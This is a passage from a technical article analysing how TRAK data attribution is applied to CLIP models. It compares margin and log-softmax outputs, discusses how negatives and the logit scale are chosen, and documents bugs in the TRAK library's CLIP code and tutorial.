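After defining the sum of margins, Park and colleagues write it out in terms of similarities:

$$-\log\sum_{1\le j\le n}\exp(S_{ij}-S_{ii}) - \log\sum_{1\le j\le n}\exp(S_{ji}-S_{ii})$$

The expanded formula gives a different quantity because its sums run over every $j$, including the match at $j=i$, which contributes $e^0 = 1$ to each sum. For pair 1, the first sum is $1+e^{-1}+e^{-4} = 1.386$, and minus its logarithm is −0.327, which is $\log p_1$. The formula therefore adds the two log-softmax scores, $\log p_1 + \log p_2$, which gives −0.470 for pair 1 instead of 2.824. Restricting both sums to $j \neq i$ would make the two lines agree.

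In the ICML 2023 version, Park and colleagues move this derivation to an appendix, where they repeat both the uncorrected formula and the claim that it reduces the problem to logistic regression. It is unclear from the text alone which of the two outputs their CLIP experiments used.

The slip matters because the outputs are not interchangeable. The sum $\log p_1 + \log p_2$ is $-L_i$, and the paper advises against using the loss as $f$. With this choice, $L = -f$ is linear in $f$, so the loss passes the convexity test but has no curvature. If one linearises $-L_i$ for every pair, the approximate training objective is linear in the parameters and generally has no minimum, so there is no Newton step. One can still compute a Gram matrix from these gradients, but the logistic-regression argument no longer justifies including it in the formula.

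### When margins and log-softmax scores rank pairs differently

In one direction, the two outputs are closely related:

$$\log p = -\log(1+e^{-f}), \qquad \nabla\log p = (1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The margin and the log-softmax score are nearly equal for a match that the model gets badly wrong. At $p = 0.01$, the margin is −4.60 and the log-softmax score is −4.61. The gap between them grows as $p$ increases. Going from $p = 0.99$ to 0.999 raises the margin by 2.3 but the log-softmax score by only 0.009.

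For one direction and one trained model, replacing the matching margin with the log-probability $\log p$ on the query side only multiplies every training pair's score by the same positive number, $1-p$ for the query, so the ranking doesn't change. The scale still matters when adding up scores over many queries. A query at $p = 0.99$ counts a fiftieth as much as one at $p = 0.5$, so the total mostly reflects the queries on which the model does poorly.

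An LDS test can be equally insensitive. It uses rank correlation, and $\log p$ always rises with the margin, so recording one instead of the other doesn't change the result if each subset has one trained model. With several models per subset, averaging their outputs can change how the subsets rank. If two models trained on one subset have margins of 0 and 4, and two trained on another both have 1.5, the first subset has the higher average margin (2 against 1.5) but the lower average $\log p$ (−0.36 against −0.20).

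Adding the two directions breaks the equivalence on the query side as well. The summed margins have gradient $\nabla f_1 + \nabla f_2$, while the summed log-softmax scores have gradient $(1-p_1)\nabla f_1 + (1-p_2)\nabla f_2$. With pair 1 as the query, the second output gives the image-to-caption direction about twice the weight of the other. Take two training pairs, A and B, with the following effects on each margin:

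| | Effect on $f_1$ | Effect on $f_2$ | Summed margins | Summed log-softmax scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.81 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.97 |

A ranks first under one output and B under the other. The rankings agree again when $p_1 = p_2$ for the query.

Averaging over models has a similar effect even in one matching direction. The same query may have $p = 0.5$ in one of TRAK's models and 0.95 in another. Margins weight both models equally, whereas log-softmax gives the first model ten times the weight of the second. Under log-softmax, a training pair with margin scores of 1 and 5 in the two models therefore ranks below one with scores of 3 and 2, although its average effect on the margin is larger.

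The biggest changes are on the training side, because the output also enters the Gram matrix there. If $f = \log p$, each feature vector is multiplied by $1-p_i$, and its contribution to the Gram matrix by $(1-p_i)^2$. The correct weight in the last factor is now 1, since the loss is exactly $-f$. Using log-softmax features with TRAK's usual weight applies the factor $1-p_i$ twice. In the image-to-caption direction, pair 1 normally has about eight times the weight of the red bus, but applying the factor twice raises this to 62 times.

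A simple example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose 100 easy pairs, all with $p = 0.99$, share one feature, and 25 hard pairs, all with $p = 0.5$, share another. The query depends equally on both features, and each pair has one direction. The first row of the table keeps the curvature weights $p(1-p)$ of logistic regression, which TRAK omits.

| Training-side choice | Score of an easy pair | Score of a hard pair |
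|---|---|---|
| Margin features, weight $1-p$, curvature weights kept | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Margin features, weight $1-p$ (TRAK) | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| Log-softmax features, weight 1 | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Log-softmax features, weight $1-p$ | 0.010 | 0.040 |

With margins, TRAK gets the order right but exaggerates the gap from a factor of 8 to 200. Log-softmax features with their correct weight reverse the order, because well-learned pairs contribute almost nothing to the Gram matrix and its inverse then inflates their scores. With the wrong weight, the two errors happen to cancel, but that isn't a good reason to use it. The differences should usually be less extreme with real data, where features overlap and probabilities vary within a group, but the choice on the training side can still change the order of the scores as well as their scale.

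### Changes since 2023

Later work has revised TRAK's weights and outputs for classifiers, language models and image generators, but not for CLIP. The most relevant revision, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), drops the factor $1-p_i$. Many models assign the correct class so much probability that the softmax saturates and $1-p_i$ becomes zero, which makes the example's score zero too. Khaddaj et al. report that this saturation sharply reduces the LDS, and that removing the factor doesn't hurt and often helps.

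This seems to contradict Koh and Liang, who found that leaving out the training-loss factor gave high scores to examples with almost no influence. The 125-pair example suggests a partial explanation. In the full logistic-regression formula, the weight $1-p$ and the curvature weight $p(1-p)$ largely cancel when pairs that share a feature have similar probabilities. TRAK drops the curvature weight but keeps $1-p$. Dropping both gives scores of 0.010 and 0.040, much closer to the first row of the table than TRAK's usual 0.0001 and 0.020. Another possible reason is that a pair the model learned early has almost no loss at the end of training, however much it contributed earlier.

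Saturation is a realistic problem for CLIP. At a logit scale of 100, a match that beats its only serious competitor by 0.18 in cosine similarity has a probability that rounds to one in single precision. In the fine-tuning runs of Liu and colleagues, where the loss fell below 0.001 on most measured batches, nearly all the weights would be tiny. Dropping the weights would also avoid having to choose a single weight for a pair with two probabilities. But the score would then treat both directions alike, regardless of how much loss remained in each, so it wouldn't solve the problem that the two-row version addresses.

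The same issue arises for language models, where one number replaces many losses instead of two. Park and colleagues sum the margins over all masked words, and Khaddaj and colleagues average them over all predicted words. The sum or average determines the total loss no better than $f_1+f_2$ does for CLIP. (The formulas in their appendix omit the logarithm from the margin, but the loss identity that follows requires it.) *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists TRAK with and without the weights as separate methods for language models, and their results differ widely.

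Work on image generators suggests that the output with the best theoretical justification may not perform best. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes D-TRAK, a 2023 adaptation of TRAK to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. D-TRAK improved attribution by replacing the training loss with other functions, such as a squared loss, on both the training and query sides. The same could be true of CLIP, so the case for margins over log-softmax scores, and for two rows over one, needs retraining experiments as well as algebra.

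Small differences in rank probably don't deserve much attention, whichever output one uses. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's approximations can change the exact ranking of training points considerably, but that TRAK still reliably identifies the most influential ones. These errors occur even with a suitable output, and the mismatch between CLIP's two losses and their summed margins adds to them. If margins and log-softmax scores put the same few hundred pairs at the top in a different order, the order may well be noise, but if they select different pairs, the choice of output has affected the part of the ranking that TRAK is supposed to get right.

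## Choosing the negatives: training batch, random sample or fixed reference set

A pair's margin is defined only for a chosen set of negative captions and images. In the three-pair batch, the beach photo has an image-to-caption margin of 0.951 because its negatives are "dog on grass" and "red bus". If we replace the grass pair with an unrelated pair that has similarity 0 to both the image and the caption of pair 1, the margin rises to $4-\log(e^0+e^0) = 3.307$, even though the model hasn't changed.

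| Negatives for the beach photo | Margin $f_1$ | $p_1$ | TRAK weight $1-p_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog on grass", "red bus" | 0.951 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| an unrelated caption, "red bus" | 3.307 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| a second "dog on a beach", "red bus" | −0.018 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

The choice of negatives also determines what the attribution measures. The model has to recognise the beach to prefer "dog on a beach" to "dog on grass", but it only has to recognise a dog to prefer that caption to unrelated ones, such as a caption about a bus. Training photos of dogs indoors could therefore rank high when the negatives are unrelated captions and low when the negative is "dog on grass". Either choice is legitimate for the query, but the negatives for a training pair should match those it was trained against.

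### The gradient as a weighted average

Differentiating the image-to-caption margin gives

$$\nabla f_1 = \nabla S_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\nabla S_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{S_{ik}}}$$

This is the match's gradient minus a weighted average of the negatives' gradients, whose weights sum to one. The other direction works the same way, with images as negatives. Each negative's weight is its share of the negatives' total push in the loss. For the beach photo, the grass caption again has a weight of 0.953 and the bus caption has the rest. With two unrelated captions as negatives, each would have 0.5.

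The logit scale controls how evenly the weights spread. Take three negatives with cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05:

| Logit scale | Weight at 0.25 | Weight at 0.10 | Weight at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 14.3 (start of training) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 (the cap) | over 0.999999 | 0.0000003 | 0.000000002 |

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at a logit scale of 1 no negative can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. Code that omits the logit scale therefore compares the match with roughly the plain average of the negatives, and hard negatives have little effect.

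The number of negatives works against the scale. Suppose one hard negative leads $m$ others by a cosine gap of $\Delta$, and the others are all equally similar to the image. With $s$ for the logit scale, the hard negative's weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-s\Delta}}$$

The hard negative holds half the total weight when its lead is $\Delta = \log(m)/s$. At a scale of 100, this lead is 0.064 in a batch of 600 and 0.104 in a batch of 32,768. At the initial scale of 14.3, the lead for the larger batch would be 0.73, so early in training the easy negatives outweigh it because there are so many of them.

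In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) observed this dilution when they fine-tuned an OpenAI CLIP model on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. For each pair, they generated a hard negative by changing one keyword in the caption and editing the image to match. This hard negative received more than 32% of the total push at a batch size of 256, but less than 20% at 1,024. A margin computed with 256 negatives can therefore point in a noticeably different direction from one computed with 1,024, even if both samples contain the same hard negative.

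Adding negatives also lowers the margin. If the average of $e^{S_{ij}}$ stays the same, going from $m$ negatives to $N-1$ subtracts $\log\frac{N-1}{m}$ from each directional margin. Going from 599 to 32,767 negatives subtracts 4.0. This constant has no gradient, so it doesn't affect the query side, but it does change TRAK's weight on the training side. A match with a margin of 4 among 599 negatives has $1-p = 0.018$, and subtracting 4.0 raises this to 0.5, about 28 times as much. Anyone who uses a smaller sample than the original batch should subtract the constant before computing $p$.

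### Four sources of negatives

The easiest source of negatives is the batch that the attribution code has just loaded. This follows Park and colleagues' definition, which sums over a random batch, and it needs no extra images or captions. Exact gradients still take a lot of compute, because each of the $N$ margins depends on all $2N$ encodings and requires its own backward pass through them. The scores are reproducible only if the data order and batch size are saved. Even then they aren't comparable across pairs, since a dog photo that shares a batch with five other dogs gets a lower margin than the same photo among buses. Without shuffling, neighbours in the file may be related, for instance several captions of one image. Lowering the batch size to save memory also changes the margins, and at a batch size of one there are no negatives and the margin is infinite.

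Drawing a fresh random sample for each pair removes the dependence on file order. With stored embeddings, this requires only one dot product per negative, and a saved random seed makes it reproducible. However, the margin is noisy at high logit scales. Suppose a photo's match has a cosine of 0.30, one rare caption has 0.25, and all the others have 0.10. At a scale of 100 with 599 negatives, the margin is 5.0 if the sample contains the rare caption and 13.6 if it doesn't. At a scale of 14, the same caption would shift the margin by only about 0.01. Two equally difficult pairs can therefore get very different margins and weights by chance. The sampled margin is also biased. Because the logarithm is concave, its expected value for a given sample size is higher than the margin based on the true average of $e^{S_{ij}}$. The noise is independent between draws, so averaging over TRAK's many models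 reduces it if every model gets a new sample.

A fixed reference set is one collection of images and captions that serves as the negatives for every pair, much like the fixed list of classes in a classifier. Class prompts such as "a photo of a dog" are a special case. Each model has to encode the collection only once, and the outputs are exactly reproducible. However, the choice of collection introduces a bias that averaging over models can't remove. If the set has many dogs and no vehicles, every bus pair looks easy in every model, and TRAK gives it almost no weight.

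Using the whole training set as negatives avoids sampling. For 100,000 pairs, this requires 10 billion similarities, which a GPU can compute in seconds from stored embeddings. For CLIP's original 400 million pairs, it requires $1.6\times10^{17}$, and the caption embeddings alone would take up about 410 GB at 512 half-precision numbers each. *NeuCLIP* (Wei, Lin and Yang, 2025) approximates the whole set with less compute during training by replacing all captions with 4,096 learned vectors that summarise them, and all images with another 4,096. When the dataset was increased from 1.37 million to 13.7 million pairs, the error of this approximation grew only slightly, while the error from using ordinary batches grew a lot. Fitting such vectors to an already trained model might also approximate the whole training set for attribution with little compute, though the vectors wouldn't correspond to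 actual captions.

But the whole training set is the wrong target for most CLIP models. Wei and colleagues call the batch gradient biased because its average differs from the gradient of a loss that compares each pair with all the others. That is a fair criticism of batches as a way to optimise the whole-dataset loss, but a standard CLIP model learned from those biased gradients. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) expresses CLIP's objective as an expectation over random batches of a fixed size. On the training side, the best target for such a model is therefore a pair's average loss over random batches of the original size. The whole training set is appropriate for models trained with a global contrastive loss. It is also appropriate on the query side, for someone who wants to know how well a match stands out from everything in the dataset.

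### Averaging over several batches

Averaging over $K$ random batches estimates this target, and the sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$. It matters what one averages. Suppose pair 1 appears in two batches, one with the grass pair and one with the unrelated pair in its place. In the image-to-caption direction:

| | With the grass pair | With the unrelated pair | Average | From the average margin |
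|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.951 | 3.307 | 2.129 | 2.129 |
| Loss | 0.327 | 0.036 | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Weight $1-p$ | 0.279 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.106 |

Averaging the margins first understates both the loss and the weight. It also weights the two batches equally in the gradient, although the batch with the grass pair contributed about eight times as much to training. The training-side gradient should therefore be an average of loss gradients, each computed with its own $p$. With stored embeddings this adds little computation, because one can average the $K$ losses and then run a single backward pass.

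Researchers who filter training data for CLIP already use such an average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, score each candidate pair by its loss under an existing CLIP model, averaged over 10 random batches of 32,768 from the data they want to filter. They call the score s-CLIPLoss, and their code repository uses an earlier name, negCLIPLoss. Multiplied by the temperature and halved to average the two directions, it is

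$$-\,u_i\cdot v_i + \frac{1}{2s}\Big[\log\sum_j e^{S_{ij}} + \log\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}\Big]$$

averaged over the batches. The bracket corrects for vague pairs. A caption with the word "image" in it may have a high cosine similarity to almost any picture, which makes its own match look better than it is, but it also raises the second sum.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues kept the best 30% of 110 million web pairs and trained a new CLIP model on them. Selecting by s-CLIPLoss gave 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.4% for cosine similarity alone. The averages over 38 tasks were 32.9% and 32.2%. Computing the embeddings took about 50 GPU-hours, and computing the scores took about 5 more. With five or more batches, s-CLIPLoss consistently beat cosine similarity. This shows that the selection is stable enough to be useful, but the scores of individual pairs, which attribution depends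 on, could still be noisy.

They also varied the batch size and the scale, with a smaller CLIP model as the scorer:

| Batch size | Logit scale | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 100 | 33.6% |
| 16,384 | 100 | 33.0% |
| 32,768 | 14 | 32.7% |
| 32,768 | 1,000 | 24.4% |

Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between the first three rows may be noise. The last row is clearly worse, and is below the 25.6% that training on all the data achieved. At a scale of 1,000, the score probably depends almost entirely on the most similar candidate. If that candidate is the match, the score is close to zero, so all the pairs that the model gets right have about the same score.

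Another scoring model was trained with a batch size of 16,384 and a scale of 14, but its results were somewhat better with a batch size of 32,768 and a scale of 100. Data filtering can use whichever settings work best, but attribution has to use the model's own settings because they define the loss it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues prove that the bracketed term differs by $O(1/\sqrt{|B|})$ between two independent random batches of size $|B|$. However, the proof involves a constant of $e^{s}$, or about $10^{43}$ at a scale of 100, so it guarantees very little at realistic batch sizes. Comparing the scores from two independent sets of batches would be a better check.

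Not all later selection methods need a batch-independent score. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that filter the dataset before training from those that select pairs within each batch during training. Averaging suits dataset filtering and attribution because both must compare pairs that may never appear in the same batch.

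### Holding the reference embeddings constant

Storing the negatives' embeddings saves a great deal of computation, and the tutorial code for the TRAK library does so. It also changes the gradient. By the product rule, the derivative of a similarity with respect to the encoders' parameters has two parts:

$$\nabla S_{ij} = s\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} v_j + \Big(\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} u_i\Big]$$

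If $v_j$ is a stored constant, the second part of the gradient disappears. CLIP's two encoders have separate parameters, so in the image-to-caption direction the image encoder's gradient is still exact. The text encoder's gradient includes only the contribution from the matching caption, not those from the negative captions. In the caption-to-image direction, the encoders' roles are reversed. Storing $v_j$ doesn't change the margin's value, so comparing outputs won't reveal the missing gradient.

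The method therefore misses some real influences. The beach photo's margin depends on where the model places "dog on grass", and other training pairs with captions about grass affected that placement. With constant embeddings, these pairs can affect the margin only through features that also influence the beach photo or its caption.

Treating the negatives as constants can also give a high score to a training pair that doesn't change the margin. Suppose the pair's effect on the parameters raises the photo's cosine similarity to every caption by 0.01. The match and the negatives gain equally, so the true margin doesn't change. But a gradient that treats the negatives as constants includes only the match's gain, so at a scale of 100 it predicts that the margin rises by 1.

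Keeping 600 negatives live, however, means a backward pass through 600 captions for each image instead of one. One compromise is to re-encode only the negatives that hold most of the weight and keep the rest constant. In the example with one rare caption at a cosine of 0.25, that caption has 99.98% of the weight at a scale of 100, so re-encoding it alone recovers nearly the whole gradient. This compromise would work less well at low scales or when thousands of easy negatives share the weight. It is a suggestion based on the formula and needs testing.

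A fixed reference set consists of fixed images and captions, but their embeddings must come from the model being analysed, because separately trained CLIP models don't share a coordinate system. TRAK's averaging over models and the LDS both involve many models, so each model has to encode the set again.

### Building a reference set

A reference set is most useful on the query side, where the best negatives are pairs from outside the training data. If the set contained training pairs, removing one and retraining would change the output both through what the model learned and through how well it encodes that negative. The set must also exclude the query's own caption and image, since including them would turn the margin into the log-softmax score.

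The right set size depends on the logit scale. Suppose the cosine similarities between an image and the wrong captions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a scale of 100, half of the expected sum of $e^{S_{ij}}$ comes from captions more than three standard deviations above the mean, which are about one in 740 captions. A set of 600 would contain 0.8 of these on average, and a set of 32,768 would contain 44. At a scale of 14, the most similar third of the captions would account for half the sum, and 600 would be plenty. Real similarities won't follow this curve exactly, so the practical test is to draw two separate sets of the same size and compare the training pairs ranked highest with each. If the rankings differ much, the sets are too small.

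Near-duplicates make one competitor count several times. Ten copies of "red bus" instead of one would lower the grass caption's weight in the beach photo's margin from 0.953 to 0.668, although the extra copies add nothing new. Keeping only one caption or image from each group of near-duplicates avoids this.

False negatives do more damage, as the second "dog on a beach" in the opening table shows. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that they become likely in large batches and narrow domains. If one caption in a thousand fits a given photo, a set of 600 contains 0.6 of them on average and a set of 32,768 contains 33, so a set large enough to capture enough hard negatives also brings in false ones. Dropping the captions that the analysed model scores highest would also remove the model's real mistakes, so it is safer to identify false negatives with a different model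 or human labels. *Selective Contrastive Learning For Gloss Free Sign Language Translation* (2026) uses a separately trained model to score and select negatives during training, which reduces the influence of noisy or invalid ones. This improved translation but required an extra training stage.

The training-side output should keep duplicates and false negatives among its negatives. CLIP's loss counted them as wrong answers, so an output that leaves them out no longer describes what the pair contributed to the loss.

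The set should also match the query's domain. For a photo of a sparrow, captions of other small brown birds would test whether the model can tell the species apart, whereas 600 random web captions would mostly test whether it recognises a bird, and the top-ranked training pairs would then probably show all kinds of birds. But a set made up only of close competitors can be too hard. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), adding 128 synthetic hard negatives raised a small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 10.4% to 11.0%, but adding 2,048 lowered it to 3.1%. That result concerns training, so it is only loosely relevant to attribution, but it is a reason to include ordinary captions alongside the hard ones, or to report results for the two kinds separately.

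## What the TRAK library computes for CLIP

Park and colleagues released TRAK as a Python library with a ready-made output for CLIP. This output stores a collection of embeddings as constants and draws a random sample of them as negatives for each pair. The library's current release is 0.3.2, according to PyPI's *Release files for traker 0.3.2* (traker is the library's name on PyPI, the Python package index). RepositoryStats' *MadryLab / trak* dates the release to 17 January 2024 and shows at least one later commit to the GitHub repository. The code below was on the documentation site on 17 June 2026, so an installed copy may differ slightly. Users had filed 53 issues by March 2025, which may include some of the problems below.

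### The algorithm

The CLIP code in TRAK is a class called `CLIPModelOutput`. Simplified, its three main functions are:

```
get_embeddings(model, loader, size = 50,000):
    U, V = zeros(size, d), zeros(size, d)
    fill U and V with image and caption embeddings, without gradients
    N = size

get_output(model, image, caption):
    u, v = model(image, caption)             # with gradients
    J = 300 indices from 0..N-1, without replacement, index j has weight j
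    f1 = -log( sum over j in J of exp(u·V[j] - u·v) )
    f2 = -log( sum over j in J of exp(U[j]·v - u·v) )
    return f1 + f2

get_out_to_loss_grad(model, batch):
    S = logit_scale * (image embeddings · caption embeddings)
    p1, p2 = diagonals of the row softmax and the column softmax of S
    return 1 - (p1 + p2) / 2
```

`get_output` returns the sum of the two matching margins, as long as the random sample of 300 stored pairs doesn't include the pair itself. This sample supplies both the negative captions and the negative images. Each training pair gets its own sample, even when several pairs are processed together, because TRAK computes the per-pair gradients with a PyTorch option that randomizes separately for each example.

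`get_out_to_loss_grad` returns the single weight $\bar w$, which does not enter the Gram matrix. To get the final scores, TRAK averages the unweighted scores and the weights separately over all models, then multiplies the two averages. The result can differ from the average of the weighted scores. For example, if a pair has an unweighted score of 4 and a weight of 0.5 in one model, and a score of 0 and a weight of 0.1 in another, TRAK computes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while the average of the weighted scores is 1.0.

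The scores also have no natural unit, because TRAK divides each model's inverse Gram matrix by the average size of its entries to avoid numerical problems. A score of 2 therefore doesn't predict that the margin will change by 2, and scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one run.

### Differences between the paper, the tutorial and the code

| | Paper | Tutorial's printed formula | Code |
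|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the output | cosine, no logit scale | cosine, no logit scale, misplaced exponentials | cosine, no logit scale |
| Candidates | a random batch | the batch | 300 stored pairs, later ones likelier |
| The pair itself | left out of the margin, included in the expanded formula | included, but adds zero | included if the draw picks it |

The tutorial's formulas are wrong as printed. TRAK writes the loss with $\exp(-S_{ij})$ where CLIP has $\exp(S_{ij})$, so minimising it would push matches apart. The printed model output is

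$$-\log\sum_{j}\big(e^{-S_{ii}} - e^{-S_{ij}}\big) - \log\sum_{j}\big(e^{-S_{ii}} - e^{-S_{ji}}\big)$$

For the beach photo, the first sum is $0 - 0.031 - 0.982 = -1.013$, which has no real logarithm. The formula is undefined whenever a match beats all its negatives, that is, for every pair the model gets right. The code correctly subtracts the similarities before taking the exponential. TRAK's *API reference* gives a different formula for the same function, with no exponentials and the sign of a loss.

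The features and the weights also use different logit scales. Suppose the three-pair batch came from a model with a logit scale of 20, so that the beach photo's cosines with the three captions are 0.20, 0.15 and 0. `get_output` doesn't scale the cosines, so with the other two pairs as negatives it returns −1.115 instead of 2.824, and the grass caption has 54% of the negatives' weight instead of 95%. `get_out_to_loss_grad` does multiply the cosines by 20 before its softmax, so the weight it computes depends on hard negatives that hardly affect the feature vector which that weight multiplies.

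The class has an option for the scale, but it only affects the weights. The option is misleadingly named `temperature`, even though TRAK multiplies the cosines by it. TRAK's image classifier divides by a parameter of nearly the same name. A user who passes CLIP's usual temperature of 0.07 gets an almost uniform softmax, and should instead pass 1/0.07, or about 14.3. If the user doesn't set the option, the class takes the scale from the first checkpoint it processes and uses it for all the others. This matters little if every model finished training at the same scale, but more if the checkpoints come from different stages of one run.

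The random draw isn't uniform either. The code passes the indices 0 to $N-1$ to PyTorch's `multinomial` function, which treats its input as sampling weights. The first stored pair therefore has weight 0 and is never drawn. With 50,000 stored pairs, the last quarter supplies about 44% of the negatives and the first quarter about 6%. If the file is sorted by topic or source, most negatives come from the topics or sources near the end. In the tutorial's store of 600, the last pair has about an 80% chance of being in any one draw.

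The problem is worse if the loader supplies fewer pairs than `size`, because the remaining rows stay at zero but the draw treats them as ordinary embeddings. If `size` is left at its default of 50,000 and only 10,000 pairs are loaded, the zero rows make up 96% of the sample, or 288 of the 300 negatives, because they come last. A zero vector has a similarity of zero to everything and contributes no gradient, so the features are close to those of plain cosine similarity.

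The tutorial fills the store with training pairs, so a pair in the store can be drawn as its own negative. This has little effect without a logit scale, because it adds one term of similar size to 299 others, but it becomes a serious problem once the scale is corrected. Suppose the scale is 100 and the match's cosine similarity is 0.10 higher than that of every true negative. The image-to-caption margin is 4.30 with 300 true negatives, but −0.01 if one of the 300 is the match itself. In the latter case, the gradient through the image encoder also shrinks to about 1% of its correct size, while the matching caption's contribution through the text encoder is unaffected.

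### Why the tutorial's scores should all be zero

The tutorial's training loop passes one image and its caption to the library at a time. This works for `get_output`, which takes its negatives from the stored embeddings. But `get_out_to_loss_grad` doesn't use those embeddings and compares only the pairs in the batch that the user loads. With a single pair, $S$ is a 1 × 1 matrix, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so both matching probabilities are 1 and the weight is exactly 0.

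Every training pair gets this weight in every model. The library multiplies the averaged scores by the averaged weights at the end, so the final scores should be zero for every query. Someone who looks only at the top-ranked images could easily miss this, because sorting a list of zeros still puts some images at the top.

The CLIP class also returns its weights in the wrong shape for batches of more than one pair. The other output classes return a column with one row per example, but the CLIP class returns a flat list. TRAK stores the weights in an array with one column, and NumPy can't fit a flat list of $B$ numbers into $B$ rows of one column unless $B = 1$. A batch of two or more pairs should therefore cause an error, so the published CLIP code appears to either produce scores of zero or crash. Adding `.unsqueeze(-1)` to the end of the last line in `get_out_to_loss_grad` fixes the shape.

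The tutorial's code probably fails before it returns the zeros. It passes the class `CLIPModelOutput` as the task, but the library creates an instance only when the task is the string `"clip"`. Without an instance, the number of negatives stays at 0 instead of being set to 300, and PyTorch raises an error when the code tries to draw a sample of size 0. According to a comment in the tutorial, passing `"clip"` also works, and that version should run to the end and return zeros.

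Park and colleagues removed top-ranked pairs and retrained, which requires scores that aren't all zero. Their abstract links to the repository as code for using TRAK and reproducing their work, but their CLIP experiments must have used an earlier version, separate scripts or a modified copy. The library's `get_output` is some evidence that they meant the margins and not the log-softmax scores in their expanded formula, but it doesn't establish what the experiments ran.

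Someone who has already run the tutorial's loop can remove the factor $1-p$ from the scores without rerunning it, because the library saves the training features and the query gradients to disk before it applies the weights. Multiplying these two matrices for each model and averaging the results over the models gives the scores without the factor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that this version works at least as well for classifiers. The scores still have the problems with the scale and the draw.

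Even with the shape fixed, a pair's weight depends on which other pairs the user loads in the same batch. Pair 1 has a weight of 0.206 in the three-pair batch, 0.194 in a batch with only the grass pair, and 0.018 in a batch with only the red bus. Larger batches would help, but GPU memory limits their size. For a CLIP model with 150 million parameters, each pair's gradient takes up 0.6 GB in single precision, so an 80 GB GPU can handle at most about 100 pairs at a time.

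A better fix is to compute the weight from the stored embeddings as well. Once the logit scale is included, $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-f_1})$ and likewise for $p_2$, so the margins already determine the weight. The random draw is also unnecessary, because comparing a pair with all 50,000 stored embeddings takes a fraction of the time of computing one gradient. Using all the embeddings also makes the output reproducible.

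### Several checkpoints

In their README, Park and colleagues explain how to average over several models in general, by loading each checkpoint in turn to compute features for the training data, then loading each one again to process the queries. This is enough for classifiers, but for CLIP the stored embeddings must also be recomputed for each checkpoint, and neither of TRAK's loading functions does this. The tutorial calls `get_embeddings` once, which is enough because it uses a single checkpoint.

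If a user follows the general recipe with that one call, the library compares the second model's image embeddings with caption embeddings from the first model, whose coordinates are unrelated. The code raises no error because the vectors still have the right number of dimensions. At the library's default scale, the matching pair's contribution to the gradient is still correct, but the library subtracts a meaningless average from it. At the trained scale, the most weight would go to negatives whose embeddings happen to lie near the image's. Successive checkpoints of one training run cause smaller errors because their embeddings change gradually.

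Calling `get_embeddings` after every `load_checkpoint` and again after every `start_scoring_checkpoint` fixes the problem. The order also matters because the loading functions switch the model to evaluation mode and `get_embeddings` doesn't. A ResNet-based CLIP model still in training mode normalises its activations with statistics from the current batch, and the tutorial's batches for `get_embeddings` contain a single pair.

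The second call also allows different negatives for queries. By default, queries are compared with the same store as the training pairs. Filling the store with a separate reference set before processing the queries changes the query side but not the training features.

### Settings to fix and report

| Setting | Library's behaviour | What to fix and report |
|---|---|---|
| Code | release 0.3.2 | the release or commit, and every change to `CLIPModelOutput` |
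| Stored pairs | up to 50,000, in the loader's order | their source and number, and whether they overlap with the training pairs or queries; `size` no larger than the number loaded |
| Negatives per pair | 300, favouring later entries | all stored pairs, or a uniform draw with its size and random seed |
| Logit scale | none in the features, the first checkpoint's in the weights | each checkpoint's own scale in both |
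| Weight $1-p$ | depends on the loaded batch | the candidates behind $p$, or the fact that the weight was left out |
| Projection | 2,048 numbers per gradient, no regularisation | the number used, which must be below the number of training pairs unless `lambda_reg` is positive |
| Precision | half | single precision, at least for a comparison run |
| Checkpoints | embeddings not refreshed | how many, and that each had its own embeddings |

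The simplest way to keep a pair from being its own negative is to store held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, because `get_output` doesn't receive the pair's index and so can't exclude it.

The number of negatives and the stored embeddings belong to the class, so all CLIP outputs in one Python process share them. If one output is created with 300 negatives and another with 3,000, both use 3,000. Runs with different settings also need separate save directories. When TRAK opens an existing directory, it checks the projection and the size of the training set, but it doesn't record the negatives or the logit scale. It then skips training pairs it has already processed, so a second run with different negatives would reuse the old features, and the change would appear to make no difference.

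## One-directional scores, plain similarity and zero-shot margins

TRAK's CLIP class always adds the two matching directions, but the query side allows any differentiable output. Many questions about a CLIP model concern only part of the symmetric loss. For example, searching a photo library requires finding the right image for a text, and classifying photos requires finding the right text for an image. The table lists five narrower outputs, with values for pair 1 of the three-pair batch at a logit scale of 20.

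| Output | Formula | Pair 1 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-caption margin | $f_1 = S_{11} - \log\sum_{j\neq 1}e^{S_{1j}}$ | 0.951 | Why this caption for this image? |
| Caption-to-image margin | $f_2 = S_{11} - \log\sum_{j\neq 1}e^{S_{j1}}$ | 1.873 | Why this image for this caption? |
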